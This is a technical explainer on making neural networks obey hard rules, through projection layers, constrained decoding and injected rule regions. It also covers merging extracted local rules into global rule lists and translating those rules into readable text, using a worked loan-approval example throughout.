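Suppose a bank has to divide a budget of 10 between two branches, the first branch can have at most 5, and the network suggests 7 and 5. It is easy to correct the total or the limit separately, so a program can alternate between them:

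1. Remove half of the excess from each branch, which gives 6 and 4.
2. Reduce the first branch to its limit, which gives 5 and 4.
3. Restore the total by adding half of the shortfall to each branch, which gives 5.5 and 4.5.

Each repeat of steps 2 and 3 halves the remaining excess, so the amounts approach 5 and 5. After ten rounds, the first branch is within 0.001 of its limit.

Πnet also separates equations from limits. It adds variables so that a limit on a combination, such as twice one amount plus another, becomes a limit on a single variable. Simply alternating between the equations and the limits would reach a permitted point, but not always the one nearest the network's original output, so Πnet uses Douglas–Rachford splitting, which repeatedly pulls the answer back towards that output.

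The layer stops after a set number of iterations, often 50 in the tests. Its output then satisfies the equations but may still slightly exceed a limit. Grontas and colleagues accept violations of up to 0.001. A bank that can't accept any violations could set the limit slightly lower than necessary.

Training the network requires calculating how the projected output changes when the original output changes. Tracing this through every iteration would use a lot of memory. Πnet instead uses the fact that once the iterations have converged, another iteration would leave the result unchanged. Differentiating that condition gives a system of linear equations, and its solution is the required rate of change.

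Sometimes that rate is zero. In the budget example, the projected amounts stay at 5 and 5 after any small change to the suggested 7 and 5. If 4 and 6 would have been better, this example gives the network no signal to move towards them.

### Projecting during training or only afterwards

It would be simpler to train an ordinary network and add the projection only when the network goes into use. Grontas and colleagues compared this approach with using the projection during training as well. They used artificial optimisation problems, each with 100 outputs, 50 equations and 50 inequalities, in which the network had to minimise a known objective function. The network trained without projection had soft penalties instead.

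| | Projection in training and use | Projection only in use |
|---|---|---|
| Average excess cost over a conventional solver | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Average excess cost after more training | 0.07% | no improvement |

Both versions obeyed the constraint equally well and differed only in the quality of their answers. Grontas and colleagues explain the difference with a simple problem in which the best output without a constraint is x + 2, but the constraint allows at most x. Projecting x + 2 gives x. However, the cost has a second low point, and the best permitted output is x − 2. A network trained with the projection can find x − 2, while one trained without the constraint still learns to output x + 2.

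In some problems, training without the constraint fails completely. For example, if profit always grows with the size of a loan, a network trained without a cap on loan size will output ever larger loans.

The tenfold difference comes from one artificial benchmark, and it may be smaller where the network's ordinary outputs rarely break the rule. The lender's debt limit affects only 25 applicants, so there is little to gain there. When the network is trained with the layer, the loss depends only on the projected output, so training does not push the original output back towards the permitted set. Removing the layer later, perhaps to make the system faster, could therefore produce more violations than an ordinary network would.

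Projection itself is fairly fast. On problems with 1,000 outputs and a complicated objective function, Πnet took about 6 milliseconds, while the conventional solver took 10 seconds. The solver was faster on a single small problem with a simple objective function.

### Following curved constraints

Some constraints are neither convex nor made up of straight pieces. For example, a robot may have to stay outside an oval obstacle, but the straight line between two safe positions may pass through it. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) handles such constraints by repeatedly replacing them with straight-line approximations.

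Suppose the rule is y² ≤ 4 and the network's output is 3. The violation r is 9 − 4 = 5. The slope J, which is the rate at which y² changes with y, is 6. The layer then subtracts

J · r / (J² + ε)

from the output, where ε is a small number that shortens the step. With ε = 0.3, this is 30/36.3, so the output moves from 3 to 2.174. The next two steps bring it to 2.0095 and 2.0002. It gets very close to 2 but always stays slightly above it.

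For several outputs and constraints, J becomes a matrix and the step becomes

y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹ r

where I is the identity matrix. The calculation includes constraints that the output already satisfies, so that fixing one violation is less likely to cause another. Without ε, each step would have to leave the straight-line approximations of those satisfied constraints exactly where they were, which can keep the output from ever reaching the permitted set. The damping relaxes this.

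Goertzen and colleagues prove that the violations shrink towards zero, but only under certain conditions. One condition is that the output never reaches a point where it violates the constraints but no small step would reduce the violation. For example, if the rule were y² ≥ 4 and the network's output were 0, the slope would be 0, so every step would also be 0. The obstacle in their test has such a point at its centre, although the other constraints might still move the output away from it.

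The proof also requires a large enough ε, which would have to be above 23 for y² ≤ 4 and outputs up to 3. A value of 0.3 worked well in the calculation above, but the theorem does not cover it. Goertzen and colleagues used 0.3 in their experiment without showing that it met their condition.

The task in that experiment was to plan ten steps for a simple wheeled vehicle that had to avoid an obstacle. Over 100 starting positions, with 500 iterations each, the largest violation of the position limits was 0.006. The largest mismatch with the equations of motion was 0.058, and the average was 0.001. These errors are small, but they show that the "hard" constraints were met only approximately. An engineer should check the final output and have a fallback, such as stopping the vehicle, in case the remaining violation is too large.

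### Ruling out words as a language model writes

A language model produces its output one token at a time, so a program can enforce a rule at each step. In constrained decoding, the program sets the probability of every forbidden token to 0 and scales up the others before the model selects the next token.

For simple rules, the program tracks the text with an automaton, which is a fixed set of states and the moves between them. Suppose a letter to an applicant with debt above 7 must contain the word "declined" and must never contain "approved". The automaton needs one state for before "declined" appears and another for after. The program blocks "approved" in both states, and blocks the end of the letter until "declined" has appeared. A real automaton needs more states to track partly written words, since a word may consist of several tokens.

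Looking up the blocked tokens is fast, but the number of states can grow quickly. If a letter has to mention ten facts in any order, the automaton needs a separate state for each combination of facts already mentioned, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. With 20 facts, there are more than a million.

Blocking tokens can also produce strange text. Suppose a model writes only two-word letters, starting with "Happily" 80% of the time and "Sadly" 20%. After "Happily", it writes "approved" 99% of the time and "declined" 1%. After "Sadly", it writes "declined" 90% of the time. If the program blocks "approved", either first word is still possible, so 80% of applicants receive a letter that reads "Happily declined".

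The problem is the same as with the correction layers. Early choices stay fixed, and later ones have to fit around them. A better method would take into account how likely each beginning is to lead to a permitted ending:

- "Happily declined": 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008
- "Sadly declined": 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

Among permitted letters, "Sadly declined" should therefore make up about 96%. An arithmetic circuit, like those used for semantic loss, can calculate such sums for some simple probability models. Long texts from a large language model have too many possible endings for an exact calculation, so practical methods must approximate. Buleshnyi and colleagues cite circuit methods from 2023 and 2025 for text but have not yet tested them on their own benchmark.

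They did test, without blocking any outputs, a small network that predicts 15 yes-or-no outputs in sequence, taking the earlier ones into account. In the setting where ordinary networks had the most difficulty, it broke the rule in 1.1% of cases, compared with 10.5% for a network that predicts each output separately. It had learned most of the rule from training on compliant examples. Blocking would remove the remaining violations and would probably distort the answers less, because it would rarely be needed.

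### Adding a rule as a new region

If a network already consists of regions with readable conditions, a person can add a region for the rule. UMNAI's patent *Method for injecting human knowledge into AI models* describes how to do this in the company's explainable neural networks. Each rule has a trigger, which is the condition for being in the region, and an action, which gives the answer and an explanation. For the lender, the trigger is "debt above 7" and the action is "decline, because debt is above the limit".

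The new region overlaps with existing ones. In one of the patent's examples, a person adds the rule "if x is 4, the output is 0.8" to a model that already has a formula for all x up to 10, so both apply when x is 4. To resolve the conflict, the network can use a priority function that selects one rule, for example always the one a person wrote, or it can combine the answers in a weighted sum.

The output is guaranteed to obey the rule only if the rule has strict priority. For the applicant with income 10 and debt 7.2, the loan network gives an approval probability of 0.646, and the lender's rule gives 0. If the rule has a weight of 0.2 and the network 0.8, the weighted sum is 0.8 × 0.646 = 0.517, and the applicant gets the loan. The lender could also avoid the overlap by limiting the two high-debt regions to debts between 5 and 7.

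An engineer marks the rule's weights as fixed so that later training can adjust only the rest of the network. UMNAI also suggests building safety rules into hardware. However, the patent allows the final weights for overlapping regions to remain trainable. If the lender used that option, training on past approvals could reduce the debt rule's influence to almost nothing without changing the rule itself. To prevent this, the engineer has to fix the rule's condition, answer and priority.

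The patent's method also lets a person define a region and leave its output to be learned from the data. This is useful for a doctor who knows that a group of patients is unusual but not in what way. Because the output is learned, though, the method guarantees nothing about it.

The patent describes a design and is not evidence of how well it works. For one simple rule like the debt limit, the new region gives the same decisions as the line of code that runs after the network. The region's advantage is that someone reading the model sees the rule alongside the others.

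### When the rule is the problem

Training data can override a mistaken soft constraint, but a hard constraint applies no matter how much the data contradicts it. Suppose someone types 0.7 instead of 7 as the debt limit. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a network trained on past approvals would still approve most people with moderate debts. Under the hard rule, all of them would be declined, and 2,775 of the 3,125 approved applicants would lose their loans.

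The bank can easily notice such a mistake by counting how often the rule changes a decision. The correct limit changes the decision for 0.25% of the hypothetical applicants, and the mistyped limit for almost 28%. A log of these changes also helps the bank find reasonable exceptions, such as an applicant whose debt of 7.2 will fall to 3 next week when a house sale goes through.

Contradictory rules, like the debt limit and a guaranteed loan for everyone with income above 9, are harder to notice. If both applied to an applicant, a solver would report that there is no solution. If the rules were instead two lines of code run after the network, the second would override the first without reporting a conflict. Buleshnyi and colleagues use Z3 to check that every input has at least one permitted output. When they generated strict rules about inputs and outputs at random, none passed this check.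 People write rules more carefully than that, but the result is a good reason to run the check on any long list of rules.

Even a correct and consistent rule guarantees only what its formula covers. A rule that bans the word "approved" from a letter still allows "we are delighted to offer you the loan". The lender's formula includes the debt the bank has on record at the time of the application, but not the size of the new loan. Someone with a debt of 6.8 can therefore borrow 1 more and owe 7.8 without the system breaking the rule.

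## Combining local rules into one global model

The lender now has a network and a line of code that declines everyone with debt above 7. It also has a local rule for each of the network's four regions, but a compliance officer would prefer one rule model for all applicants. For a system this small, algebra is enough. Two of the regions never lead to an approval. In the other two, an applicant needs an income of at least 5 if debt is at most 5, and at least 2d − 5 if debt is higher. The higher of these two limits is always the one that applies, so the system approves a loan exactly when

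s ≥ 5 and s ≥ 2d − 5 and d ≤ 7

This rule matches the system on every applicant, and it approves 3,100 of the 10,000 hypothetical ones.

The middle condition still compares income with twice the debt. Suppose the lender wants separate limits on each instead. "If income is at least 5 and debt is at most 5, approve", with everyone else declined, misses the 600 approvals with debts between 5 and 7, so its fidelity is 94%. Adding "if income is at least 7 and debt is at most 6, approve" recovers 300 of them and raises fidelity to 97%. The global rule list is then:

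1. If debt is above 7, decline.
2. If income is at least 5 and debt is at most 5, approve.
3. If income is at least 7 and debt is at most 6, approve.
4. Otherwise, decline.

The missing 3% are all applicants that the system approves and the list declines. About 100 have debts between 5 and 6 and incomes below 7, such as an applicant with income 6 and debt 5.2. The other 200 have debts between 6 and 7, such as an applicant with income 9.5 and debt 6.5. Line 1 changes nothing now, because lines 2 and 3 already limit debt to 6, but it would still enforce the constraint if someone added a careless approval rule below it.

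A large network can yield hundreds of local rules, which nobody could combine by hand. A program that combines them may go through these steps:

1. Collect a local rule or explanation for each of many inputs.
2. Remove duplicates.
3. Merge similar rules.
4. Decide which rule wins where two disagree.
5. Prune rules that add little.
6. Add a default for inputs that no rule covers.
7. Measure fidelity, coverage and size on new inputs.

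Few programs take all seven steps, and the order varies.

### Merging rules in pairs

Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018), in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, proposed starting with a local rule for every training example, from a method such as LORE, and merging the most similar pair again and again. They measured how far apart two rules are by the inputs they cover:

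distance = 1 − (number covered by both) / (number covered by at least one)

The list's two approval rules both cover 1,500 applicants, and at least one of them covers 2,800, so their distance is 0.46.

Merging replaces two rules with the narrowest rule that covers everything either of them covered. The program repeats this until only one rule is left and records the merges as a tree. Cutting the tree at different heights gives rule sets of different sizes. Pedreschi and colleagues chose among them using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that improves with agreement with the black box and worsens with each additional rule.

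For the two approval rules, the merged rule is "if income is at least 5 and debt is at most 6, approve". It recovers the 100 missed approvals with debts between 5 and 6, but also approves 100 people whom the system declines, such as an applicant with income 5.5 and debt 5.9. Fidelity is still 97%, so the merged rule does better on the criterion because it replaces two rules with one. But the difference may matter a great deal to the lender, because a third of the merged rule's errors are loans that the system would not make, while the original list's errors were all refusals.

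Pedreschi and colleagues first tested merging on COMPAS data on more than 10,000 people, with a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) as the black box. Merging reduced about 600 LORE rules to about 50. They describe the merged rules' fidelity only as comparable to that of the unmerged rules and of a single decision tree, and call for much more extensive testing.

Members of the same group later developed the idea into a program called GLocalX. It also merges rules in pairs, starting with the most similar, but how it merges them depends on whether they give the same decision. If they do, it widens them into one rule. If they give opposite decisions, it narrows one so they no longer overlap. For example, "if income is at least 7, approve" conflicts with "if debt is above 7, decline", and narrowing the first gives "if income is at least 7 and debt is at most 7, approve".

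### Building boxes from many explanations

Merging one pair at a time can lock in an early mistake. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025), in *CFIRE*, instead look at all the explanations for a class together. Their method needs only a local explainer that scores how much each input contributed to a decision. For each class, it works as follows:

1. For every example that the network assigns to the class, keep the inputs with more than 1% of the total score.
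2. Find sets of inputs that occur together in at least 1% of these explanations.
3. For each set, draw the smallest box around the examples whose explanations contain it. If the box also contains examples from other classes, use a decision tree to divide it into smaller boxes.
4. Choose the box that covers the most examples, then the one that covers the most of those remaining, and so on until all are covered.

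Step 2 could produce an enormous number of sets, because every subset of a frequent set is also frequent. CFIRE therefore keeps only closed sets. A set is closed if adding any other input would reduce the number of explanations that contain it. For example, if every explanation that contains debt also contains income, {debt} is not closed, because {income, debt} occurs just as often. In one of the paper's examples, 19 frequent sets reduce to 7 closed ones. Closed sets also give narrower boxes, because they limit more inputs.

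Müller and colleagues tested CFIRE on 14 datasets and trained 50 networks on each, because equally accurate networks can reach the same decisions for different reasons. They compared CFIRE with Anchor, which adds conditions to a rule until the rule is precise enough. Anchor could use as many rules as were needed to cover the examples. The table shows F1 scores, measured against the network's decisions, for six of the datasets.

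| Dataset | F1, CFIRE | F1, Anchor | Rules, CFIRE | Rules, Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home credit | 0.86 | 0.89 | 14.0 | 68.5 |
| Spam emails | 0.87 | 0.76 | 9.2 | 21.7 |
| Dry beans | 0.91 | 0.87 | 34.5 | 64.0 |
| Abalone | 0.81 | 0.77 | 25.2 | 11.8 |
| Vehicles | 0.55 | 0.61 | 19.5 | 36.6 |
| Wine | 0.66 | 0.87 | 4.3 | 10.4 |

Anchor had the higher F1 score on 8 of the 14 datasets, but usually needed many more rules. When Müller and colleagues limited Anchor to as many rules as CFIRE used, it failed to produce usable rules for every class in 564 of the 700 networks, while CFIRE failed in 13. CFIRE was also much faster on large problems. For the spam emails, CFIRE took about three minutes to extract the candidate rules, and Anchor took just over two hours.

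### Explainers that disagree

CFIRE's result depends on the explainer. Müller and colleagues ran it with KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP; LIME, which fits a simple model to altered copies of an input; and integrated gradients, which adds up how the output changes as the input moves away from a neutral starting point. They kept the set of rules that was most accurate on the examples. On the wine data, the F1 score was 0.70 with LIME and 0.40 with integrated gradients. Only 120 networks had one explainer that was best on every measure, and that explainer varied between networks.

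Rule sets with similar scores can also describe the same network differently. For one network that predicts whether people will give blood, LIME led to rules about how recently and how much they had donated. Integrated gradients led to rules that also included the time since their first donation, and used recent donation as a condition for the opposite class. The two rule sets had F1 scores of 0.899 and 0.895. If a bank published one such rule set as "the reasons" for its decisions, it would be giving only one of several equally good descriptions.

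Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *From large language models to small logic programs*, found that explainers disagreed even more about BERT, a 2018 language model that is small by current standards. They trained it to sort texts in nine datasets, including spam messages, questions and tweets about moral issues, and applied seven explainers. Most pairs of explainers gave almost unrelated scores to the same words. The scores from SHAP and LIME were uncorrelated, though both work by altering the input.

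The researchers didn't try to reconcile the explainers. Their method, GELPE, builds a separate rule list from each one:

1. Average each word's score over all the texts, and keep the K highest-scoring words for each class. Adding the scores up instead would favour common words over important ones.
2. Also keep pairs of these words that occur close together.
3. Record which of these words and pairs each text contains.
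4. Fit a decision tree to BERT's answers, and turn each path into a rule.

Rules built from the words LIME selected agreed with BERT on up to 94.0% of the test comments from YouTube videos, while the best rules built with LRP, a gradient-based explainer, agreed on 70.0%. For text messages, the SHAP and LIME rules agreed with BERT on only 86% to 87%. A program that never reported spam would have done about as well, because about 87% of the messages are legitimate.

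The hardest cases were tweets in which BERT had to recognise moral values. The table shows five explainers on tweets about the 2016 US election, with 250 words per class.

| Explainer | Fidelity | Rules | Average conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 70.5% | 16 | 4.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 74.1% | 72 | 8.1 |
| LIME | 76.7% | 131 | 10.8 |
| Gradient sensitivity | 76.8% | 369 | 17.9 |
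| Attention tracing | 69.1% | 360 | 20.5 |

Going from 16 rules to 131 adds about six percentage points, and the next 238 rules add almost nothing. Even the longest lists disagree with BERT on nearly a quarter of the tweets, probably because the presence of a few words is weak evidence of a tweet's meaning. GELPE would not apply directly to a model that writes free text, because such a model doesn't choose among a few labels as BERT does here.

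### Settling conflicts

Rules from different neighbourhoods often overlap and disagree. Suppose a program has collected two local rules for approval, "income is at least 7" and "income is at least 8", and has the lender's rule that debt above 7 means a decline. A rule's confidence is the share of the applicants it covers for whom it matches the system. The three rules have confidence 0.67, 0.69 and 1, respectively. All three apply to someone with income 9 and debt 8.

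| Method | Approve | Decline | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, debt rule first | not reached | applies | decline |
| One vote per rule | 2 | 1 | approve |
| Votes weighted by confidence | 1.35 | 1 | approve |
| Most confident rule wins | 0.69 | 1 | decline |

Weighted voting would approve 600 of the hypothetical applicants with debts above 7, even though one of the rules is a debt limit that is always right. The two approval rules are nearly the same, so the vote counts almost the same mistake twice. Removing near-duplicate rules before the vote would help, as would averaging the confidence on each side instead of adding it.

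Pedreschi and colleagues used a form of weighted voting, while CFIRE uses the most accurate rule that matches the input. Its rules for a blood-donation network include "no donation" for a total amount between 250 and 4,250, and "donation" for an amount between 1,250 and 8,500 with a last donation one to four months ago. Someone who has given 2,000 and last donated three months ago satisfies both. Choosing the more accurate rule is sensible for a description, but accuracy is only an estimate from a sample. If "income is at least 8" were right by chance for every sampled applicant, it would tie with the debt limit.

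As with rules added as new regions, a constraint is safe only if it comes first in a fixed order. But a fixed order makes individual rules harder to understand on their own. GELPE's rule lists are ordered, and the last rule in one list for YouTube comments labels a comment as spam. That rule applies only if none of the previous 31 did, so readers have to read all of them to know which comments it covers.

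### Choosing which rules to keep

Answer set programming lets a person state what a good set of rules looks like and leaves the search to a solver. Takemura and Inoue (2024), in *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*, use it to select rules from models that combine many decision trees. These are not neural networks, but the selection step would work the same way on rules from a network. Every path through every tree becomes a candidate, and the solver receives its length, accuracy and coverage. The user then adds three kinds of statement:

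- what to choose, such as between one and five rules per class
- what to forbid, such as rules that cover less than 2% of the examples, or more than 30 conditions in total
- what to optimise, such as high accuracy, high coverage or little overlap between rules

The lender could also forbid any approval rule that applies to someone with debt above 7. The solver would then never select such a rule, however accurate it was on past decisions.

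One of Takemura and Inoue's optional constraints can exclude useful rules because it compares rules individually and ignores how they work together. It excludes a rule if another is at least as good in both accuracy and coverage and better in one. In the loan list, line 2 has higher coverage than line 3 (25% against 18%) and is more accurate on its own (94% against 87%). The constraint would therefore remove line 3, even though line 3 covers 300 approvals that line 2 misses.

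In tests on 14 datasets, the selected sets usually contained only one or two rules. For random forests trained on COMPAS data, the solver reduced an average of 23,254 candidates to a single rule, which matched the forest's predictions for 75% of people. RuleFit, a method that combines weighted rules and original inputs in a linear model, matched them for 94% but used about 175 terms. Takemura and Inoue did not set the solver to optimise this agreement, called fidelity, and suggest that doing so could improve it.

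In *From MLPs to Logic* (2026), Alsowail, Ho and Mackie instead test the rules together. They train a network on medical records, fit a decision tree to its predictions and turn the tree into rules. They then compile the rules into a second network, which executes them. This second network multiplies the values of the conditions within each rule, so one false condition makes the whole rule false. When two rules predict the same class, it combines their values a and b as a + b − ab.

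The simplest way to find unnecessary rules is to remove one, recompile the network and measure its accuracy again. Alsowail and colleagues did this for single rules, pairs and groups of three. With 14 rules for classifying breast tumours, that took 469 experiments. Removing one rule for benign tumours cut accuracy from 0.89 to 0.36, while removing three others together raised it to 0.92. A shorter list may also be more accurate, because rules that conflict with better ones can cause errors.

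Removing one rule at a time underestimates the contribution of rules that overlap. If a list contains two copies of the same rule, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both may greatly reduce fidelity. Shapley values, from game theory, avoid this by averaging a rule's contribution over every possible order of adding the rules. A model that declines everyone matches the loan system on 69% of applicants. The two approval rules add the following percentage points of fidelity.

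| Rule | Added first | Added second | Shapley value | Loss if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income at least 5, debt at most 5 | 25 | 10 | 17.5 | 10 |
| Income at least 7, debt at most 6 | 18 | 3 | 10.5 | 3 |

The Shapley values add up to 28 percentage points, the total gain from 69% to 97%. Alsowail and colleagues calculate how much each rule contributes to the model's prediction for each patient, then rank the rules by the average size of their contributions. They compare this ranking with removal and with a quicker ranking based on which inputs mattered most in the decision tree.

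| | Wisconsin Breast Cancer | Diabetes Health Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| All extracted rules | 0.89 (14 rules) | 0.72 (31 rules) |
| After removal tests | 0.92 (11 rules) | 0.73 (28 rules) |
| After ranking by inputs | 0.90 (5 rules) | 0.66 (11 rules) |
| After ranking by Shapley values | 0.92 (4 rules) | 0.73 (8 rules) |

Reducing the model to four rules with 92% accuracy is impressive, but the accuracy gain over the full set may not be real. The accuracies in the breast cancer removal tests are all multiples of 1/171, and 171 is 30% of the dataset's 569 cases, so the researchers seem to have compared rule sets on the same test cases they used for the final result. The rise from 0.89 to 0.92 is about five patients, and choosing the best of hundreds of combinations could produce that gain by chance. Comparing the rule sets on a separate validation set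 would have avoided this problem.

The paper also defines fidelity but gives no figure for it. The network and the four rules have similar accuracy but could still disagree on up to 14% of patients, so the rules may work well as a replacement for the network without describing it well.

### Inputs that no rule covers

A set of local rules usually leaves some inputs uncovered. CFIRE's boxes end at the most extreme example they contain, so if the highest income in the sample is 9.8, an applicant with income 9.9 may match no rule. These tight limits are reasonable in a description, but they reduce coverage. On the wine data, CFIRE's rules were right 85% of the time when they applied, but their F1 score was only 0.66, partly because some wines matched no rule.

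A default answer applies when no rule does, and it can affect the model's output more than the rules do. Takemura and Inoue use the most common class as the default. For a chess dataset, their method selected one rule from over 9,600 candidates in a random forest, and fidelity was 53%. That rule seems to have predicted the same class as the default, so the model would have given the same answer for every position. For the lender, declining is the safer default because it can't break the debt limit.

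Fidelity also depends on how researchers count inputs that no rule covers. In *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches*, Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues extract a local rule for every training image and keep the rules with the widest coverage until every training image has one. If no rule applies to a new image, they count the rule set as agreeing with the network. By that definition, "if income is at least 5 and debt is at most 5, approve" would have a fidelity of 100% without any default, although it covers only 25% of applicants. Researchers should therefore report coverage separately from fidelity on covered inputs.

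Fidelity can also be high because one class is rare. In census data where 6% of people had high incomes, Takemura and Inoue's rules agreed with a random forest on 97% of them all. But the forest agreed with only 4% of the rules' high-income predictions. A lender who approves few loans should measure agreement on approvals and refusals separately.

### Checking the combined rules against the constraint

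Once the rules are in one model, a solver such as Z3 can check the constraint for every possible input. It searches for a counterexample, in this case an applicant with debt above 7 whom the list approves. Only lines 2 and 3 approve anyone, and line 2 requires debt of at most 5 and line 3 debt of at most 6. The list therefore never breaks the constraint, even for combinations of income and debt that no sample contains.

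The formula has to include the method for settling conflicts. If the lender used weighted voting to settle conflicts among the three rules, checking the debt rule alone would find nothing wrong. If the formula also included the vote, the solver would find a counterexample, such as the applicant with income 9 and debt 8.

Another way to check is with a decision diagram, a flowchart of yes-or-no tests in which identical parts appear only once. For the loan list, the first test could be whether debt is at most 5. If it is, the next test is whether income is at least 5. If it isn't, the next tests are whether debt is at most 6 and income is at least 7. Every path to an approval includes a yes to "debt is at most 5" or "debt is at most 6", so no approval can have a debt above 7.

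Software for these diagrams often treats each test as an unrelated yes-or-no variable. It might then report a violation that can't happen, such as one for an applicant whose debt is both at most 5 and above 7. The engineer has to specify that a debt of at most 5 is also at most 6 and at most 7. Checking a finished diagram is fast, but its size can grow exponentially with the number of tests and can depend heavily on their order.

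As with the earlier surrogate list, this proves nothing about a network that the rules only imitate. If the lender deleted the line of code that enforces the debt limit, the list would still pass the check, but the network would again approve the 25 forbidden applicants.

If the bank executes the list, the proof applies to its actual decisions and the constraint always holds, but the list rejects 300 applicants whom the bank is willing to accept. The exact rule from the start of this section avoids these rejections. Algebra shows that this rule gives the same output as the network with the debt limit on every input, so a proof about the rule holds whichever of the two the bank runs.

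## Translating rules into readable text

The lender's four-line list is short enough to read as it is. Most extracted rules look more like "s ≥ 7 ∧ d ≤ 6 → approve", often among dozens of similar lines, but applicants and loan officers need sentences. Somebody has to turn the formulas into text without changing their meaning, and readers then have to work out from that text who gets a loan.

### Templates and grammars

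A template assigns a fixed phrase to every symbol. For the loan rules, s becomes "income", d becomes "debt", ≥ becomes "is at least" and ≤ becomes "is at most". The third line of the list then reads "If income is at least 7 and debt is at most 6, approve". Each phrase stands for one symbol, so anyone can turn the sentence back into the formula. A programmer who corrects a faulty phrase also corrects it in every rule that uses it.

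Templates produce stiff text and can't simplify a rule. They can also make the order of operations ambiguous. The exact rule for the loan system requires s ≥ 2d − 5, which a simple template turns into "income is at least two times debt minus five". For a debt of 6, that could mean an income of at least 7 or, if the reader subtracts first, at least 2.

The last line of the list, "Otherwise, decline", gives a rejected applicant no reason. A program can look up which tests the applicant failed. Someone with income 6 and debt 5.2 fails line 2 because of the debt and line 3 because of the income, so the letter could say "You would get a loan if your debt were at most 5 or your income were at least 7".

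A grammar adds rules for word order, agreement and verb forms, which makes the text more natural and lets one program produce text in several languages. But people have to write all of these rules, and the grammar ensures only that each sentence is well formed, not that two differently worded sentences mean the same thing.

### Text from the network's own structure

Templates need a rule to translate, and some networks can supply one for each decision. Carrow, Erwin and colleagues, in *Neural Reasoning Networks*, a paper from the 2025 AAAI conference, build a network in which every hidden node is an "and" or an "or". Its inputs are degrees of truth, as in fuzzy logic. An "and" node usually calculates

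1 − Σ |wⱼ| · (1 − xⱼ)

and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. Here xⱼ is the truth of input j and wⱼ is its weight. With truths of 0.9 and 0.6 and weights of 1 and 0.5, the node gives 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. A negative weight means "not", so the node uses 1 − xⱼ in place of xⱼ.

To explain a prediction, a program works through the network as follows:

1. Start at the output and work back towards the inputs. At each node, calculate how true each input has to be for the node to reach its value, and keep only the inputs that are true enough.
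2. Move every "not" down to an individual condition and remove repetition. For example, "income above 5 and income above 7" becomes "income above 7".
3. Drop any alternatives that do not hold for this case, and join everything that remains with "and".
4. Print each condition with a description of its input.

Joining all the conditions with "and" keeps the text short but can make the requirements seem stricter than they are. A loan applicant with income 8 and debt 4 satisfies both approval lines, which combine into "income is at least 7 and debt is at most 5". Everyone who fits this description gets a loan, but at that level of debt an income of 5 would have been enough. The applicant might wrongly conclude that they would have been refused with an income of 6.

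In the paper's example, the network predicts whether house prices in California are above the median. The example explanation for each outcome lists eight conditions, such as "The median income was between 5.349 and 6.091". Carrow and colleagues say the explanations match intuition. But the conditions on bedrooms and occupancy are the same in both, so they don't help a reader see why the predictions differ.

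On 22 datasets, the networks predicted about as well as random forests. Carrow and colleagues counted the conditions in the explanations and found an average of 14.8, compared with 21.3 for methods that give every input an importance score. They also disturbed one input at a time to check whether the inputs with high importance scores affected accuracy most. The rank correlation was 0.80, compared with 0.79 for SHAP applied to a random forest and 0.74 for another interpretable network.

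Neither measure tests whether people understand the text, and Carrow and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no user study. The size comparison is also generous, since a condition with two limits takes longer to read than a single score. Importance scores don't test the sentences themselves. A more direct test would be to find other houses that meet all eight conditions and check whether the network makes the same prediction for them.

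### Language models as translators

A language model can write more natural sentences than a template and needs no hand-written phrases, but it may leave things out or make things up. *Rule2Text* (Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li, 2025) measured how often this happens. Its rules come from knowledge graphs (databases of facts such as "this hotel is a luxury resort") rather than from neural networks. The program AMIE found patterns in these facts and wrote them as if-then rules with at most three parts. In these rules, relation names are often cryptic and variables appear as "?a" or "?b".

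Three annotators with experience in logic scored each explanation without knowing which model had written it. They rated correctness (whether the text included every part of the rule in the right logical order) and clarity (how easy and natural the text was to read) from 1 to 5. They also counted missing and invented items.

In an early round, adding two worked examples to the prompt made no real difference. Including the type of each variable helped more, because the model doesn't have to infer, for example, that "?b" is a sports championship event. The table shows average scores for 100 rules from Freebase, a large general knowledge graph.

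| Model and prompt | Correctness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, rule only | 3.94 | 4.12 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with variable types | 4.21 | 4.19 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with types and reasoning steps | 4.28 | 4.26 |
| GPT-4o mini, with types and reasoning steps | 4.45 | 4.53 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, with types and reasoning steps | 4.67 | 4.70 |

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, naming the types reduced missing relations from 0.10 to 0.07 per explanation but raised invented ones from 0.09 to 0.13. The number of invented entities hardly changed, at about one for every five explanations. All three models are now old, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

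If a database has no types, a model can infer them from examples. Gemini scored 4.53 for correctness with types inferred this way. In one case, all three examples happened to be about tennis, so it described a rule about athletes in general as one about tennis players, though the text was easy to read.

A high correctness score doesn't mean that the rule is true. AMIE accepted any rule that was right in at least 10% of the cases it applied to. Gemini translated one rule as "Luxury resorts are in the high-end price range". The sentence expresses the rule accurately, but it sounds like a statement about all luxury resorts, and the rule may have many exceptions. Adding the rule's confidence to the text would fix this.

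Human scoring is slow, so Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li also used Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the annotators' scores. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.59. The judge is therefore fairly good at ranking explanations, but its absolute scores are less reliable.

Finally, they fine-tuned Zephyr, a small open model that a hospital could run on its own computers, on 400 explanations for each of two subjects. They scored its output with ROUGE, which measures how much of a reference text's wording also appears in the model's text. The score rose from 0.02 to 0.78 for biomedical rules and from 0.10 to 0.33 for general knowledge.

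The biomedical improvement is probably real but smaller than it looks. BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words, rose only from 0.38 to 0.55 after fine-tuning. The ROUGE score of 0.02 before fine-tuning seems too low for texts with a BLEU of 0.38. The reference texts also came mostly from Gemini, so part of the gain may come from copying its style.

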